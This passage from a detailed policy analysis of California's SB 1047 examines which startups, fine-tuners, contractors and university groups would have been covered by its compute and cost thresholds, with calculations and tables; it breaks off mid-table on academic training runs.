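Wiener's claim was too broad in the other direction. In his July 1 letter, he stated several times, without qualification, that startups were not covered. Other supporters were more careful. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* claimed that the "vast majority of AI startups" would have few or no new duties. Ten days before his letter, Wiener had told Politico that the bill should not affect *small* startups.

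The Assembly committee also seems to have expected that a startup might train a covered model. In its June analysis, in the California Legislature's records, the committee denied that the bill would create "exorbitant costs for startups seeking to train large models". It would have had little reason to discuss those costs if no startup could be covered.

Some young companies had enough money to train a covered model. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and in May 2024 it announced a $6 billion funding round, enough to pay for more than thirty training runs at $175.5 million each. By early September, Musk had announced that the company was operating a cluster of 100,000 H100s. At 40 percent utilisation, a cluster of that size could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. Though young, xAI would have been covered as soon as it trained a model above both thresholds.

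Safe Superintelligence is an even clearer example because it was small as well as new. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded the company in June 2024. By September it had raised $1 billion and had about ten employees. If it had spent a fifth of that money on one training run at the prices used here, it would have had all the duties of a covered developer.

One could defend Wiener by calling any company that trains such a model a large lab, whatever its age or headcount. But that makes his claim true by definition and much less useful to a founder, who would still have to check the cost of her planned training run to know whether her company counted as a large lab.

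A heavily funded startup might still have struggled with the duties. Andreessen Horowitz argued that even well-funded AI startups spend most of their money on computing and have little left for lawyers. That may be true, but the legal costs should be compared with the cost of the training run. If compliance had cost $5 million, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would have added less than 3 percent to the cost of a $175.5 million run. A company of ten might have had more trouble finding people to do the work than paying for it.

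Most startups were far from reaching the bill's compute threshold. A startup with $20 million that spent all of it on one training run in the summer of 2024 would have reached about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly a ninth of the threshold.

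## June to August 2024: whether a state agency could lower the thresholds

A startup whose largest training run reached a ninth of SB 1047's compute threshold would have been well outside the bill's coverage only as long as the threshold stayed at 10^26 FLOP. Starting with its June 20, 2024 version, the bill would have let the Frontier Model Division change the threshold from 2027. Critics objected that this gave the Division unchecked discretion, since it could lower the threshold after the bill became law until small companies and university laboratories had duties too. The $100 million cost floor prevented this for models trained from scratch, but the bill had no floor for fine-tuned models until August 19, so the objection was reasonable for those models before then.

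### From guidance to regulations

In the spring, the Senate Judiciary Committee listed the Division's guidance as part of the "covered guidance" for developers, along with that of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. The guidance affected what a covered developer had to do, but not who was covered.

The June 5 version of SB 1047 gave nobody the power to change either number in its definition of a covered model. The Division's guidance on coverage could have explained how to apply the definition, such as how to calculate an average market price, but it could not have brought in a company below those numbers. The Division would have had more influence over the limited duty exemption, because its guidance would also have included technical thresholds and benchmarks for deciding who qualified. Strict benchmarks could have made the exemption hard to get, but only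 for developers that already had covered models.

The Assembly's privacy committee proposed the change for its hearing on June 18. Its amendments, printed with its analysis in the California Legislature's records, removed the exemption and replaced the guidance on coverage with regulations. They set a separate compute threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP for fine-tuning and required the Division to update both that threshold and the one for initial training every year from 2027. Midha's warning that the threshold "would quickly expand" appeared the day after the hearing. The version of the bill then in print did not give the Division power to update the thresholds, but the proposal was already public.

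| Version | Who could act | Compute thresholds | Dollar figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 7 to May 16 | Frontier Model Division | Guidance only | None in the definition |
| June 5 | Frontier Model Division | Guidance only | $100 million for training, fixed in the bill |
| June 20 and July 3 | Frontier Model Division | Could reset both from 2027 | $100 million for training, fixed; none for fine-tuning |
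| August 19 to the enrolled bill | Government Operations Agency | Could reset both from 2027 | $100 million for training and $10 million for fine-tuning, both fixed |

Wiener's August amendments abolished the Division and transferred its power over the thresholds to the Government Operations Agency. The Los Angeles Times (2024) correctly reported on August 16 that the plan for a new government entity was "no longer in the works", but a reader could easily have concluded that the power over the thresholds was gone too. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) mentioned that some of the Division's functions would move to the agency, but did not list them in its summary of the change.

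Neither body ever had the power to set the dollar amounts. The July 3 version of the bill required the Division to publish the inflation-adjusted amounts each year, but the consumer price index determined them. The enrolled bill kept the adjustment but dropped the publication requirement, so developers would have had to calculate the amounts themselves.

### Lowering the training threshold

The $100 million floor equalled about 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP at 2024 prices, so any training threshold below that would have had the same effect as one set at that level. The next table shows the minimum cost a run had to meet under the July 3 text for different thresholds the Division might have set, ignoring inflation.

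| Threshold chosen for 2027 | Training a new model | Fine-tuning a covered model |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | $1.76 billion | $1.76 billion |
| 10^26 FLOP | $176 million | $176 million |
| 3 × 10^25 FLOP | $100 million | $53 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | $100 million | $17.5 million |
| 10^24 FLOP | $100 million | $1.8 million |
| 10^22 FLOP | $100 million | $18,000 |

The amounts in the middle column are never below $100 million, so a startup spending $20 million on a training run would have had no duties even if the Division had set the training threshold at a single operation.

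The Division could still have covered some additional companies by lowering the compute threshold. At 2024 prices, a startup that spent $150 million on one training run would have used about 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold of 10^26. If the Division had then lowered the threshold to 8 × 10^25, a later run of the same size and price would have been covered. At those prices, lowering the threshold could have affected only runs costing between $100 million and about $176 million.

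Cheaper computing would have narrowed that range. With 3 percent inflation, the floor would have been about $106 million in 2027. If an H100 then rented for less than about $1.51 an hour, 10^26 FLOP would have cost less than the floor, and lowering the compute threshold would have covered nobody new. Raising it far enough could still have released developers from the bill. thezvi pointed out in *Guide to SB 1047* that adding a compute condition to the dollar condition can only take models out of coverage.

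The International Center for Law & Economics and other opponents described a drawback of the fixed floor in a joint letter. (The letter mentions both the $100 million figure and the limited duty exemption, so it fits the June 5 version.) They argued that because computing gets cheaper, one company could train a covered model and a competitor could train a similar one six months later without being regulated. This could have happened once the rent for an H100 fell below the break-even of about $1.42 an hour. An agency with power over the dollar figure could have corrected such cases, but it could also have lowered the floor, which startups feared.

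The letter also warned that the Division would have an incentive to investigate companies' finances to check that they weren't training covered models. This warning is harder to support from the text. The Division's listed tasks included reviewing certifications, issuing guidance and advising the Attorney General, but not inspecting companies' accounts. It could ask operators of very large computing clusters for their identity-check records, but a startup with ordinary cloud spending would not have appeared in them, at least while the thresholds stayed the same.

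### Fine-tuning before August 19

The right-hand column of the table is much more worrying for a small developer. Under the July 3 version, a person who fine-tuned a covered model past the fine-tuning threshold became the developer of a new covered model, with the full set of duties. Until 2027 the threshold was 3 × 10^25 FLOP, or about $53 million of compute. After that, the Division would choose the threshold, and the bill set no minimum cost.

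If the Division had set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP, a training run of about 7,000 chip-hours, costing about $18,000 at $2.50 an hour, would have reached it. Eight H100s could finish that run in 37 days, and a university group with 68 of them could finish it in a little over four. A startup or university group would have needed the same safeguards for that run as a large laboratory, plus yearly certifications and, from 2028, outside audits.

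The maximum penalty for a first violation would have been unclear, because the bill capped it at 10 percent of the cost of the computing "used to train the covered model". The maximum would have been about $1,800 if only the fine-tuning counted, but more than $10 million if the original training counted as well.

A low fine-tuning threshold might also have affected operators of computing clusters, even if they trained no models themselves. They would have had to identify any customer using enough computing "to train a covered model", and the bill's definition of a developer treated heavy fine-tuning as one way of performing the initial training. If fine-tuning also counted as training under the cluster rule, an $18,000 order at a very large cluster could have triggered the identity checks. The text didn't settle this, and a court might have read the clause more narrowly.

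None of this applied to someone fine-tuning a model that was not itself covered. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, fell below the threshold for initial training, so a startup adapting it would have been outside the bill however low the fine-tuning threshold went. The risk was to people who expected to work with the larger models of 2027.

Would the Division have chosen anything like 10^22? I can find no proposal for that number, and it serves here only as an example.

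The committee's reasons for wanting a movable threshold nevertheless favoured a low one. In its analysis, in the California Legislature's records, the committee noted that fine-tuning takes far less compute than initial training. It doubted that an original developer could guarantee a model would stay safe after fine-tuning that used nearly a third of the original compute. It cited leaked and possibly unreliable figures that GPT-4 had trained on 13 trillion tokens (chunks of text that a model processes), and OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens.

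Applying that ratio to a model trained with 10^26 FLOP gives:

10^26 × 200,000 / 13 trillion ≈ 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP

This would take about an hour on one H100 and cost less than $3. The calculation is crude because it assumes that both kinds of training use the same compute per token, and a change in behaviour is not necessarily dangerous. No sensible regulator would have required a safety protocol from everyone who spent $3, but the July text set no dollar minimum that would have prevented a regulator from lowering the threshold that far in response to the evidence.

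Lowering the threshold would also have moved responsibility from the original developer to whoever fine-tuned the model. A large laboratory worried about what others might do with its model could therefore have had a reason to ask for a low threshold.

The August amendments closed most of this gap by setting a $10 million minimum cost for covered fine-tuning. At 2024 prices, $10 million bought about 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so the bill would no longer have covered the $18,000 run even if the agency had lowered the threshold to 10^22 FLOP. The agency could still have extended the bill to fine-tuning runs costing between $10 million and $53 million, which few startups and hardly any university groups could have afforded.

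### The case for a threshold that could move

The committee argued that the 10^26 FLOP threshold might prove too high or too low. Better training data and model designs might one day make a 10^25 FLOP model capable of causing a critical harm, and the European Union already used 10^25 as a comparable threshold. Alternatively, models of 10^26 FLOP might turn out to be harmless. If models a thousand times larger existed in five years, rigorously testing the smaller ones might make no sense, and filings could overwhelm the Division.

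The power that the committee proposed suits the second half of the argument better than the first. An agency that could raise the threshold could have exempted developers of harmless models without waiting for a new law. But the Division could not have covered a 10^25 FLOP model, even after finding it dangerous, because such a model cost about $17.5 million in 2024, which was below the bill's cost threshold.

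The committee responded to the charge of unchecked discretion by saying that the Division's choices were "considerably constrained". The regulations had to reflect technological developments, scientific literature and widely accepted national and international standards, and had to apply to the models posing the greatest risk. But the committee acknowledged that the Division would decide both who was subject to the bill and how strictly to enforce compliance. It therefore proposed the five-member Board of Frontier Models to supervise the Division, with seats for academia, industry and the open-source community.

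This was a good answer for initial training, where the floor set a hard limit, but a weaker one for fine-tuning before August. The Division had to justify its fine-tuning threshold, but scientific literature and international standards leave room for disagreement, and none of the criteria protected developers for being small.

### What the final text told the agency to weigh

The enrolled bill, in the California Legislature's records, required the Government Operations Agency to take three things into account:

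- the computing used to train covered models identified as reasonably likely to cause or materially enable a critical harm
- similar thresholds in federal law, guidance or regulations
- input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies

The first factor concerned only models that were already covered. It would have helped the agency judge whether 10^26 was too low but would have supplied little evidence about smaller models. The agency could have looked for that evidence in the scientific literature, which it also had to take into account.

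The July 3 version aimed the thresholds at models that posed the "greatest risk" of critical harm. The final text required only "significant risk", which gave the agency more room because many more models could qualify. The two minimum dollar amounts limited how much this change affected small developers.

The final text also required the board's approval before any regulation could take effect. The board grew to nine members, including two academics with expertise in AI and one member from the open-source community. Members could not have a financial interest in a company that the board regulated, so an executive with shares in a covered laboratory could not have taken the industry seat. The agency had to write the regulations and the board could only approve or block them, although the guide by thezvi described the board itself as able to adjust the compute thresholds. If the agency adopted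 no regulations in time, the original thresholds stayed in force.

A developer near the thresholds would still have faced some uncertainty, because the agency had to revisit them every year and the bill did not specify how a lower threshold applied to existing models. Suppose a startup trained a model in 2026 with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of $140 million, and the agency lowered the threshold to 7 × 10^25 in 2027. It would have been too late for the startup to write a safety protocol before training, but it might still have owed annual statements and incident reports for as long as the model remained in use. The text supports that reading, though a court might have hesitated to impose duties on the developer of a model that the bill did not cover when it was trained.

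*SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, an explanation of the August changes, called the $10 million floor "permanent" and said that smaller fine-tuning runs would "never" produce obligations under the bill. No agency could change the figure, but a later legislature could have lowered or removed either floor by passing another bill. That bill would have needed a vote in both houses and either the governor's agreement or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. The legislature could regulate small developers in the same way without SB 1047.

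## June to August 2024: startups that build on a large model

Many startups adapt a large model that a bigger company has trained, by connecting it to their own software or fine-tuning it, instead of training one from scratch. Their founders needed to know what duties came with changing somebody else's covered model. Wiener and Andreessen Horowitz gave them opposite answers in letters a month apart.

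In his July 1 letter, Wiener wrote that "only models that cost over $100 million to train are covered". He gave a fuller rule elsewhere in the letter, under which a developer had duties if it spent at least $100 million training a model or used "massive amounts of compute" to fine-tune one.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied to the shorter version on August 2. The firm wrote that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs", and that no threshold limited which altered copies counted as covered model derivatives. It concluded that "anyone who has access to a covered model and modifies it in any way" would be subject to the law, including startups that rely on open-source models. It also counted at least three existing models above the bill's fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

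Wiener was writing under the June 20 version and the firm under the July 3 version, but both versions had the same fine-tuning threshold. Wiener left it out, and the Assembly committee's June analysis, in the California Legislature's records, also omitted it when stating that the requirements affected only models costing over $100 million to train. One page later, the analysis defined a second kind of covered model with no dollar figure. Both statements are defensible, since every model covered through fine-tuning had to start from a model that cost over $100 million. But a founder would naturally have compared that figure with her own spending, and she could have become a covered developer by spending about half as much.

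### Who counted as the developer

The committee's amendments divided altered copies of a covered model according to how much fine-tuning they had received. A copy was a covered model derivative if it was unmodified, if the changes to it had nothing to do with fine-tuning, or if the fine-tuning had used no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Fine-tuning that reached 3 × 10^25 FLOP produced a new covered model. (At exactly that figure the model fitted both definitions, which is unlikely ever to have mattered.)

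A developer was a person who performed the "initial training of a covered model". In the committee's June wording, a person could do this by training a model with "a sufficient quantity of computing power" or by fine-tuning an existing model with a sufficient quantity. Orrick described the same two routes on July 19, after the July 3 version was published. Either route had to produce a covered model, which makes "sufficient" less vague than it looks on its own. Fine-tuning produced one only if the person started from a covered model and used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

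The next table applies those definitions at 2024 prices.

| What a startup does with a covered model | What the result is | Is the startup a developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Sends it questions through the owner's paid service | No new copy | No |
| Runs an unmodified copy of published weights | Derivative | No |
| Connects a copy to a customer database | Derivative | No |
| Spends $5 million fine-tuning it | Derivative | No |
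| Spends $60 million fine-tuning it | New covered model | Yes |

Andreessen Horowitz was right that an altered copy of a model counted as a derivative no matter how little compute or money went into altering it. Even an unmodified copy counted. But the firm drew the wrong conclusion, because the bill's safety duties fell on developers of covered models, and a person who made a derivative was not a developer. The lack of a minimum helped startups, because if small changes had not produced derivatives, it would have been easier to argue that they produced new covered models.

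Some lawyers' summaries made the firm's mistake easy to make. The law firm Pillsbury wrote that the bill "regulates" both covered models and covered model derivatives. Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), another law firm, wrote in September about obligations "related to" derivatives. Both descriptions are accurate, but a reader could assume that the obligations fell on whoever made the derivative.

Some laboratories fine-tune their models on their own servers using a customer's data. The bill's definitions did not make clear whether the customer or the laboratory "performed" this training if the customer ordered more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP of it. A startup buying a few thousand dollars' worth would not have become a developer under either reading.

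### What stayed with the original developer

The bill made the company that trained a covered model mainly responsible for derivatives of that model. Before releasing the model, the company had to put reasonable safeguards in place to prevent the model and its derivatives from causing a critical harm. It also had to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace a derivative's actions back to that derivative. The company could not release the original model if a derivative posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

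Some of the laboratory's duties applied only to derivatives it controlled. It had to protect a customized version running on its own servers against theft and be able to shut it down, but it did not have these duties for a copy that a startup had downloaded.

Wiener had written that the shutdown requirement applied only to models within the developer's control. Andreessen Horowitz disputed this too, replying that the July text attached that condition only to derivatives and required a shutdown capability for every covered model. The firm had read the clause correctly but overlooked the definition of a derivative, which included unmodified copies. The original developer would therefore have needed to be able to shut down a copy on a startup's machine only if the developer controlled that copy. The enrolled bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), settled the argument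 by adding "controlled by a developer" to the clause on covered models as well.

The firm also argued that every model would in effect need a "kill switch", because nobody can know before training whether a model will be covered. That could be true for a company planning a training run close to the threshold, but a startup that has budgeted $5 million for fine-tuning knows beforehand that it won't spend $53 million.

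A startup whose fine-tuning passed the threshold became the developer of the new model and took on the duties for it. Under the enrolled bill, the original developer still had to describe in its safety protocol how its testing addressed the possibility that someone would use its model to create another covered model in a dangerous way.

Wiener pointed out that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer under ordinary tort law, whatever the developer's size. Andreessen Horowitz answered that this liability is limited in practice, because contracts govern most software use and often bar claims for purely economic losses. The bill would not have changed the ordinary liability of a startup that made only derivatives. It gave such a startup no developer duties to violate, so the Attorney General would have had no basis for suing it as a developer.

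The enrolled bill would also have protected such a startup from the laboratory that supplied its model, by voiding any clause in the terms of service that made customers pay for the laboratory's own violations of the bill. The laboratory could still have imposed other conditions or kept its model's weights private.

### Fine-tuning without a dollar floor

On the missing dollar figure, Andreessen Horowitz had read the July 3 text correctly. But the fine-tuning trigger of 3 × 10^25 FLOP was expensive to reach. With the same assumptions as before:

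3 × 10^25 / (989 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 3,600) ≈ 21.1 million chip-hours

21.1 million × $2.50 ≈ $53 million

A thousand H100s would have needed almost two and a half years to do enough fine-tuning to reach the trigger. Fine-tuning on that scale would also have been unusual. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the trigger was 30 percent of the original compute, so a startup would have had to train the model on nearly a third as much text as the original developer used, assuming the same compute for each piece of text.

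| Spent on fine-tuning | Compute bought | Share of the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 0.2% |
| $1 million | 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.9% |
| $5 million | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 9.5% |
| $20 million | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 38% |
| $53 million | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 100% |

"Regardless of training costs" was therefore literally true of the startup's own spending but misleading about its chances of being covered. It was not true of the underlying model, which still had to cost more than $100 million to train.

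A well-funded startup, though, was more likely to come under the bill by fine-tuning a large model than by training one from scratch. The startup in the earlier example spends 70 percent of its funding on computing and a third of that on its largest run. It would have had to raise about $750 million for a run from scratch to reach 10^26 FLOP, but only about $226 million to reach the fine-tuning trigger.

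SB 1047's separate thresholds for fine-tuning and for training a model could have produced results that looked unfair. A startup that spent $60 million fine-tuning a covered model would have had the full set of duties, while a competitor that spent $150 million training its own model with about 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP would have had none. This is less strange from a safety point of view, because the fine-tuned model would have had more total training compute, at over 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

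The June 5 version had drawn the line differently. A fine-tuned model stopped being a derivative once the fine-tuning used a quarter as much compute as the original training. The original developer therefore had to give those who fine-tuned its model enough information to locate the line. Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, put this more simply: the developer had to disclose its FLOP so that others could divide by four. (He also wrote the guide by thezvi mentioned earlier.)

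For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, a quarter of the original compute is 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or about $44 million of computing, so replacing that share with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP made little difference at first. For a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, a quarter would have cost about $439 million, while reaching the fixed threshold would still have cost $53 million. The fixed threshold was easier to apply, but it would have been a smaller share of the original compute as covered models grew.

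A startup would still have had to find out whether the model it was fine-tuning was covered. This would usually have been easy under the enrolled bill, which required the developer of a covered model to publish a redacted safety protocol.

### The three models above 3 × 10^25 FLOP

The three existing models that Andreessen Horowitz counted were Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and probably GPT-4. The firm compared their total training compute with a threshold that applied only to fine-tuning a covered model.

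None of the three could have been the base for such fine-tuning, because none was itself a covered model. Foley & Lardner put Gemini Ultra at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the threshold for initial training. The law firm also said in July that no existing model was covered. So no publicly known model met the fine-tuning trigger on the day Andreessen Horowitz sent its letter.

The firm also predicted that the number of covered models would "at least triple within the year", citing Epoch AI's estimate that training compute was growing 4.1-fold annually. The correct count was zero, so tripling it would still give zero. If a year's growth at that rate turned 5 × 10^25 FLOP into about 2 × 10^26, however, the leading laboratories would soon have had covered models, and the fine-tuning trigger could then have applied to them. But such growth comes largely from the biggest companies spending more on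 computing, which doesn't increase the amount of computing a startup can buy for $5 million.

The firm's better argument was about falling prices. It cited Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years at little extra cost, and concluded that it was a "virtual certainty" that the thresholds would soon cover many startups. It compared the thresholds to the limits in 1990s export controls on supercomputers, which today's smartphones would exceed.

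The export rules limited operations per second, so the smartphone comparison confuses a speed with a total. The firm's interviewer had made the same mistake in June. At the 15.8 trillion operations per second that the firm quoted, an iPhone 14 would need about 60,000 years to perform 3 × 10^25 operations.

Falling prices were still a problem for the July 3 text. If the price of an operation had halved every two years, roughly in line with Moore's Law, the cost of reaching the fine-tuning trigger would have fallen from $53 million in 2024 to $5 million around 2031. A startup that spent $5 million on fine-tuning could then have become a covered developer. "Soon" was an exaggeration, and an agency could have raised or lowered the trigger in the meantime. But the July text set no minimum cost for covered fine-tuning, whereas it set a $100 million floor for models trained from scratch.

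### The $10 million floor

Wiener's August amendments, which appeared in the bill on August 19, dealt with this. Fine-tuning now produced a new covered model only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and that computing cost more than $10 million at average market prices when the fine-tuning began. The definition of a developer now mentioned cost as well as compute and referred directly to the amounts in the definition of a covered model, which removed any remaining doubt about the word "sufficient".

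The cost floor would have made no difference to anyone in August 2024, because the required compute already cost more than five times that amount. With the compute trigger unchanged, the floor would have started to matter only when an H100, or a chip doing the same work, rented for less than about $0.47 an hour. Rental prices would have fallen that far in about five years at the Moore's Law pace, or in less than two and a half years if they had halved every year.

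The floor could have mattered much sooner if the Government Operations Agency had lowered the compute trigger in 2027 or later, as discussed in the previous section. Either way, the floor would have resolved the firm's complaint about fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". The startup that reached the trigger for $5 million in 2031 would have remained outside the bill.

The $10 million floor excluded companies with small budgets, but not every startup. With the same split of its funding as before, a company that had raised about $43 million could have afforded a $10 million fine-tuning run. Many startups raise more than that, though few would have had a good reason to spend so much of their funding adapting a single model.

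Some summaries of the final text mentioned only the dollar figures. JD Supra's *Proposed California AI Law SB 1047* gave the amounts in the definition of a developer as "$100 million and $10 million respectively" and predicted that a significant number of companies would qualify. A $12 million fine-tuning run would not have been enough, because at 2024 prices it bought about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of the bill's compute threshold for fine-tuning. A reader who saw only the dollar figures could have concluded otherwise. The compute threshold also makes the prediction about the number of companies hard to accept, at least for the first years.

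### A mistake in the definition of a derivative

The August amendments also put the $10 million figure into the definition of a derivative, where it made little sense. In the enrolled bill, a fine-tuned copy of a covered model was a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, the two definitions gave this result:

| Fine-tuning compute | Cost of $10 million or less | Cost above $10 million |
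|---|---|---|
| Below 3 × 10^25 FLOP | In neither definition | Derivative |
| Above 3 × 10^25 FLOP | In neither definition | New covered model |

At 2024 prices, a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative on this basis only if its fine-tuning cost between $10 million and $53 million. Almost all fine-tuning costs far less. The $5 million run that produced a derivative under the July version would now have produced a model that the definition did not mention.

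Most likely, someone copied the cost condition from the definition of a covered model without reversing it. A sensible version would have included fine-tuned copies that fell short of either the compute or the cost threshold. thezvi described the rule roughly this way, treating a fine-tuned model as a derivative until it reached the compute threshold. Inside Global Tech also departed from the text, reporting that fine-tuned derivatives had to use *at least* 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million, which would have made them identical to new covered models. Davis Wright Tremaine repeated the wording the legislature had passed.

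The mistake created no duties for startups. A person who fine-tuned a model for $5 million was not a developer under either the literal or the sensible reading. But the mistake could have mattered to the original developer, whose safeguards had to address harm from the covered model and its derivatives. If someone spent $1,000 on fine-tuning to remove a model's safety training and then used the altered copy to help make a weapon, the original developer might have argued that the copy was no longer its responsibility.

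That argument would have been weak in many cases. The enrolled bill separately counted a covered model "combined with other software" as a derivative, and most fine-tuned models are built into some program. The bill also required the safety protocol to address the risks of post-training modifications, a term that expressly included fine-tuning of any size.

The literal wording even left a loophole for companies that did heavy fine-tuning. To become a developer through fine-tuning, a person had to start with a covered model or a covered model derivative. A company could therefore have fine-tuned a covered model for a few dollars, claimed that the result was neither, and then spent $60 million fine-tuning the result. A court would very probably have rejected this argument, because the bill instructed courts to interpret it liberally to carry out its purposes.

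The enrolled bill also had a smaller slip in how it handled inflation. From 2026, it would have adjusted the dollar figure "in this subdivision" each year, and that subdivision contained the definition of a covered model. The $10 million in the definition of a derivative was in the next subdivision, which had no adjustment, so it would have stayed fixed while the covered-model figure slowly rose.

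### Small firms working for a covered developer

A small company was more likely to take on duties under the bill by working for a covered developer than by modifying that developer's model. The large laboratories hire outside firms to label data, test security and look for dangerous capabilities. The enrolled bill's whistleblower rules applied to covered developers and to their contractors and subcontractors of any size.

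In its June analysis, the committee had described these rules as applying to developers and recorded Wiener's commitment to keep working on them. Under the enrolled bill, a contractor could not stop an employee from telling the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner that the developer was breaking the bill's safety requirements, or retaliate against an employee who did. Both protections also covered an employee who had reasonable cause to believe that an AI model, "including a model that is not a covered model", posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if nobody had broken the law. The contractor also could not make false or materially misleading statements about its safety protocol in a way that violated state law, though a small contractor would probably not have had a protocol.

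Suppose a startup with twelve employees tests a laboratory's unreleased model to see whether it can assist with cyberattacks. One of the testers finds the results alarming and thinks the laboratory is ignoring them. SB 1047 would have barred the startup from enforcing a confidentiality agreement to stop her from going to the Attorney General, and from firing her for doing so. If the startup had tried either, she could have sought a court order against it.

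The bill put most of the paperwork on the developer. It required the developer to notify its workers of their rights, run an internal process for anonymous reports, and open that process to contractors' employees who worked on its covered models. Contractors did not have to build their own process. They also risked less money, because the bill punished retaliation with an existing Labor Code penalty instead of a percentage of the model's computing cost.

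The bill took its definition of a contractor from elsewhere in the Labor Code and did not limit these rules to contractors doing technical work. On a broad reading, the rules could have applied to the company that cleaned the laboratory's offices. In practice, they would have mattered to firms whose employees might learn about a model's risks.

The bill defined employees to include contractors and unpaid advisers who helped to assess or manage the risk of critical harm from covered models. A professor who gave a laboratory unpaid advice on biological risks could therefore have reported the laboratory to the Attorney General with the same protection as its staff.

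A startup that only paid a covered developer for access to its model was a customer, not a contractor in the ordinary sense of the word. If it also sold the developer data-labelling services, it would have had to follow the whistleblower rules, but it would still not have needed a safety protocol, an auditor or an annual statement of compliance.

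## August 2024: academic researchers and the indirect effect through open models

University researchers, like many startups, often build on models that large companies have trained. In August 2024, several warned that SB 1047 would damage their work. The best-known warning came from Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who co-directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Li wrote in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill...* (Fortune, August 6, 2024) that the bill would "cripple public sector and academic AI research".

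### What the academics and their allies claimed

Li said only once in her article that the bill might cover universities. She wrote that academic models were below the threshold "today", but that academia "would fall under SB-1047's regulation" if the country rebalanced its AI investment between the private and public sectors, which would be a large change in funding.

She also predicted that the bill would be a "death knell" for academic AI through its effect on open models. Computer science students learn by studying open-weight models, and she asked how universities would train them without access to "the proper models and data". She expected a mandatory "kill switch" to make people hesitate to build on programs they had downloaded.

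Li described the threshold as a certain amount of computing power "or" a training cost of $100 million. The July 3 version, then current, required both. A CalMatters article that Local News Matters republished that month made the same mistake. If either had been enough, the bill would have covered a $150 million training run that used less than 10^26 FLOP, but no university was planning to spend close to that much.

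Zoe Lofgren, a San Jose Democrat and the ranking member of the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on August 7 (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She argued that smaller companies could use advanced models only because bigger companies had made them available, and that developers would stop releasing open models because the bill would hold them liable when somebody else misused one. She did not claim that researchers or small companies would themselves have duties under the bill.

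In the same week, AI researchers from seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California signed a statement against the bill. According to CalChamber (2024), the publication of the state chamber of commerce, they objected that it would discourage open releases and so harm research. They also thought its near-term exceptions for open-weight models were insufficient. This too is a claim about effects. (CalChamber's own summary was out of date. It told readers that developers had to make a "positive safety determination" before training, which Wiener had made optional in April and dropped in June.)

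Mozilla (2024) made the boldest claim about coverage, in a letter of August 8 that the research group EleutherAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face also signed. The signatories thought "startups, researchers, and academic institutions" would probably pass the bill's threshold "in a short time". They wrote that parts of the bill would "directly harm" academics and small businesses that depend on open-source technology, but this harm would be indirect, because it would reach them through their dependence on other people's models.

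Three Berkeley professors, Ion Stoica, Joseph Gonzalez and Matei Zaharia, were listed first among the 228 signatories of *Open Letter*, which asked Newsom in September to veto the bill. About one in ten signatories gave a university affiliation. Gonzalez commented that the bill would kill open-source model development, which he considered essential to AI research, including safety research. William Wang of UC Santa Barbara wrote that it would divert resources from core academic programmes at the University of California. He did not explain how, and a campus without a covered model would have had no compliance costs.

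Academics were divided over the bill. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, also answered Li in Fortune. Each Fortune author had a connection to one side of the dispute. TIME reported that Li's new billion-dollar startup had taken money from Andreessen Horowitz, and according to a note under Bengio's article, Wiener's office had facilitated it.

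### Could a university have trained a covered model?

Princeton announced a cluster of 300 H100s in March 2024, which was large for a university. If all of them did nothing but train one model at 40 percent utilisation, in a year they would perform:

300 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 31.6 million seconds ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take about 27 years. Most academics had far less computing power. Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions in 2024 and found that they typically had one to eight GPUs at a time.

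| H100s working full time on one model | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 8 | about 1,000 years |
| 300 | 27 years |
| 600 | 13 years |
| 8,000 | 1 year |

A cluster is a poor guide to what researchers can do, though, because they can borrow time on a bigger machine. The models they have actually trained are a better one. A common rule of thumb puts the training compute of a language model at six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. Apertus, which two Swiss technical universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre released in September 2025, has 70 billion weights and learned from 15 trillion tokens:

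6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That makes it one of the largest academic training runs with published figures. The next table compares it with two others, with costs calculated at the $2.50 rental rate used throughout.

| Model | Who led the work | Year | Estimated FLOP | Share of 10^26 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | BigScience, a research collaboration that Hugging Face coordinated | 2022 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 0.4% | $0.7 million |
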